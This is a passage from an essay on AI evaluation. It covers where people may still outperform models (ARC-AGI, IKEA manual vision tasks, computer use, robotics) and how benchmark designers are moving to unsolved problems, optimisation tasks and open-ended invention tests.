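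Alexis Fox and co-authors won first place among the papers for giving a model the complete history of what it had seen and done and letting it search that history with code. This is another way to address the problem OpenAI found in July, that a model cannot learn if it forgets.

Much smaller systems have also made progress on ARC-AGI-2. A model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. Case and Danger describe AlexNot, a system with no neural network, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. It searches for short programs that explain a puzzle's examples, and it solved 13.33% of the public puzzles for $0.000035 each. The leading language models of May 2025 scored below 5%, although they were far more capable in general.

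### Where people may still be ahead

Leading models score near the top of ARC-AGI-3, so other tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines are most likely to involve vision, spatial reasoning or physical action. There is evidence that machines are weak in all three areas, but much of it lacks a proper human baseline.

Epoch AI devised one of the clearest examples. Its researchers laid out and labelled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, gave AI systems the instruction manual, and asked in which step each part first appears. The top systems got around 40% right. Informal trials suggested that people can do the task in well under half an hour, but Epoch AI acknowledges that it has no strong human baseline. It published the result in May 2026, several model generations ago. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports better vision in the company's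 November models, so the 40% may be out of date.

SimpleBench no longer shows a clear gap between people and models, because Claude Fable scores only about four questions out of 213 below the average of nine people. Epoch AI still finds questions that a leading model gets wrong. In May, GPT-5.5 Pro regularly missed one question from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. But people get that question wrong too, so it is not a good example of a task that is easy for people.

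Using a computer is another skill that many people have without specialist training. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer tasks, OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% at about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both scores leave plenty of room for improvement, but we could conclude that people are better only if they scored higher on the same tasks under the same conditions.

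A large gap seems most likely to remain in physical action, but models are improving there too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, quotes Anthropic's account of Fable 5.2 controlling robots to solve a puzzle cube, unscrew a bottle cap and draw a picture of a robot. On RoboDojo, which uses a simulated two-armed robot, Fable 5.2 beat the other leading models tested with the same harness. It also beat most AI systems built specifically to control robots, although Anthropic says it had not explicitly trained the model for some of the tasks it can do.

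Anthropic presents unscrewing a bottle cap as an achievement, which suggests that people remain far ahead, since an adult can do it without thinking. RoboDojo's ranking compares AI systems with each other, so it does not measure this gap. A fair human baseline would be hard to design, because a person using their own hands has a much better body than the robot, and a person steering the robot with a joystick has to learn unfamiliar controls. The most informative comparison would probably test people both ways, to separate the limits of the robot's body from those of the model controlling it.

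Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI". The label fits a model that has solved two open problems in theoretical physics but is still at an early stage with household objects.

### Expert tests without known answers

Designers of expert-level reasoning tests usually wrote questions that an expert could answer within hours and that were easy to mark. Epoch AI argues that this format is now obsolete and that designers must give up at least one part of it. They can add images, set much longer tasks, accept work that is hard to mark, or go beyond what human experts can do.

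Epoch AI took the last route with FrontierMath: Open Problems, its collection of unsolved questions. A program can judge a proposed solution because an answer can be easy to check even when it is hard to find. For example, it may be difficult to find a set of loops in a network that uses every link exactly twice, but a program can check such a set by counting. Counting through examples cannot prove that every suitable network has such a set. Designers therefore have to look for questions whose answers software can test.

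Unsolved problems have no answer key that could be wrong. They also lack the usual human baseline, because people score zero by definition when the test begins. Their difficulty is hard to measure reliably, since hundreds of mathematicians may have tried a problem and failed, or only a few people may have tried it.

Such a test is also hard to repeat. Once a model has solved a problem and its developer has published the solution, a later model may find that solution in its training data or on the web. A fair comparison would require models to attempt the problems at the same time, or developers to keep solutions secret, and few mathematicians would welcome that secrecy. Epoch AI accepts that a simple accuracy score may not suit the collection, and values each problem as a case study.

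Optimisation tasks avoid some of these difficulties because one solution can always be better than another. PostTrainBench measures how well an AI system can improve other AI models through further training, and AlgoTune measures how much it can speed up numerical programs. Researchers can record what people achieve on these tasks and keep using the tests after a machine does better. The best PostTrainBench result Epoch AI showed in May was 51.1%, and Epoch saw no reason for progress to stop there.

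Epoch AI suggests that work that is hard to mark should go to the judges who already assess such work by people. Official judges at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad marked AI solutions by the same criteria they used for human contestants. Similarly, an AI system could submit an article to a law review or enter a short-story competition. Such tests would be slow, and editors or juries might treat an entry differently if they knew a machine had written it. But these tests would measure finished work of a kind that people value, which short-answer tests cannot do.

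### Will ARC-AGI-4 still be easy for people?

The ARC Prize Foundation is moving towards open questions too. Faisal reports that the foundation wants ARC-AGI-4 to measure what it calls the "invention gap" between applying known ideas and creating new ones. The foundation had said in its account of Astra that it was exploring how to evaluate open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself.

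The case for an invention gap has weakened. In 2025, ARC Prize wrote that "only humans are capable of open-ended innovation and discovery". Since then, models have helped to prove famous conjectures. ARC Prize responds that AI can now work exhaustively through open problems once someone has stated them precisely enough for a machine to work on. On that view, people still have to decide which problems are worth stating and come up with the concepts for them.

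Few adults have ever posed an important scientific problem or invented something new to the world. If ARC-AGI-4 required such inventions, it would not be easy for people, and a machine's failure would no longer show that it lacks an ability ordinary people have. Humanity as a whole can innovate, just as a panel can score 100% on games that most of its members fail.

The foundation could keep the test easy by asking for ideas that are new to the person who has them. Children make up rules for games, and people improvise tools when they lack the right one. A task could give the player unfamiliar parts in a simulated world and ask for a device that moves a block across a gap. Many devices might work, and software could check whether the block arrived. The foundation could try each task on untrained people first, as it did for ARC-AGI-3.

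But a test with a fixed goal would repeat much of ARC-AGI-3. The player would still have to find out how the parts behave and plan a way to the goal, and a machine could try huge numbers of designs until one worked. If the player also has to choose the goal, software can't easily distinguish a good invention from a pointless one, so the foundation would need human judges or a precise measure of novelty. Human judges would make the test slower and more open to dispute, while developers could train their systems to score well on a novelty formula.
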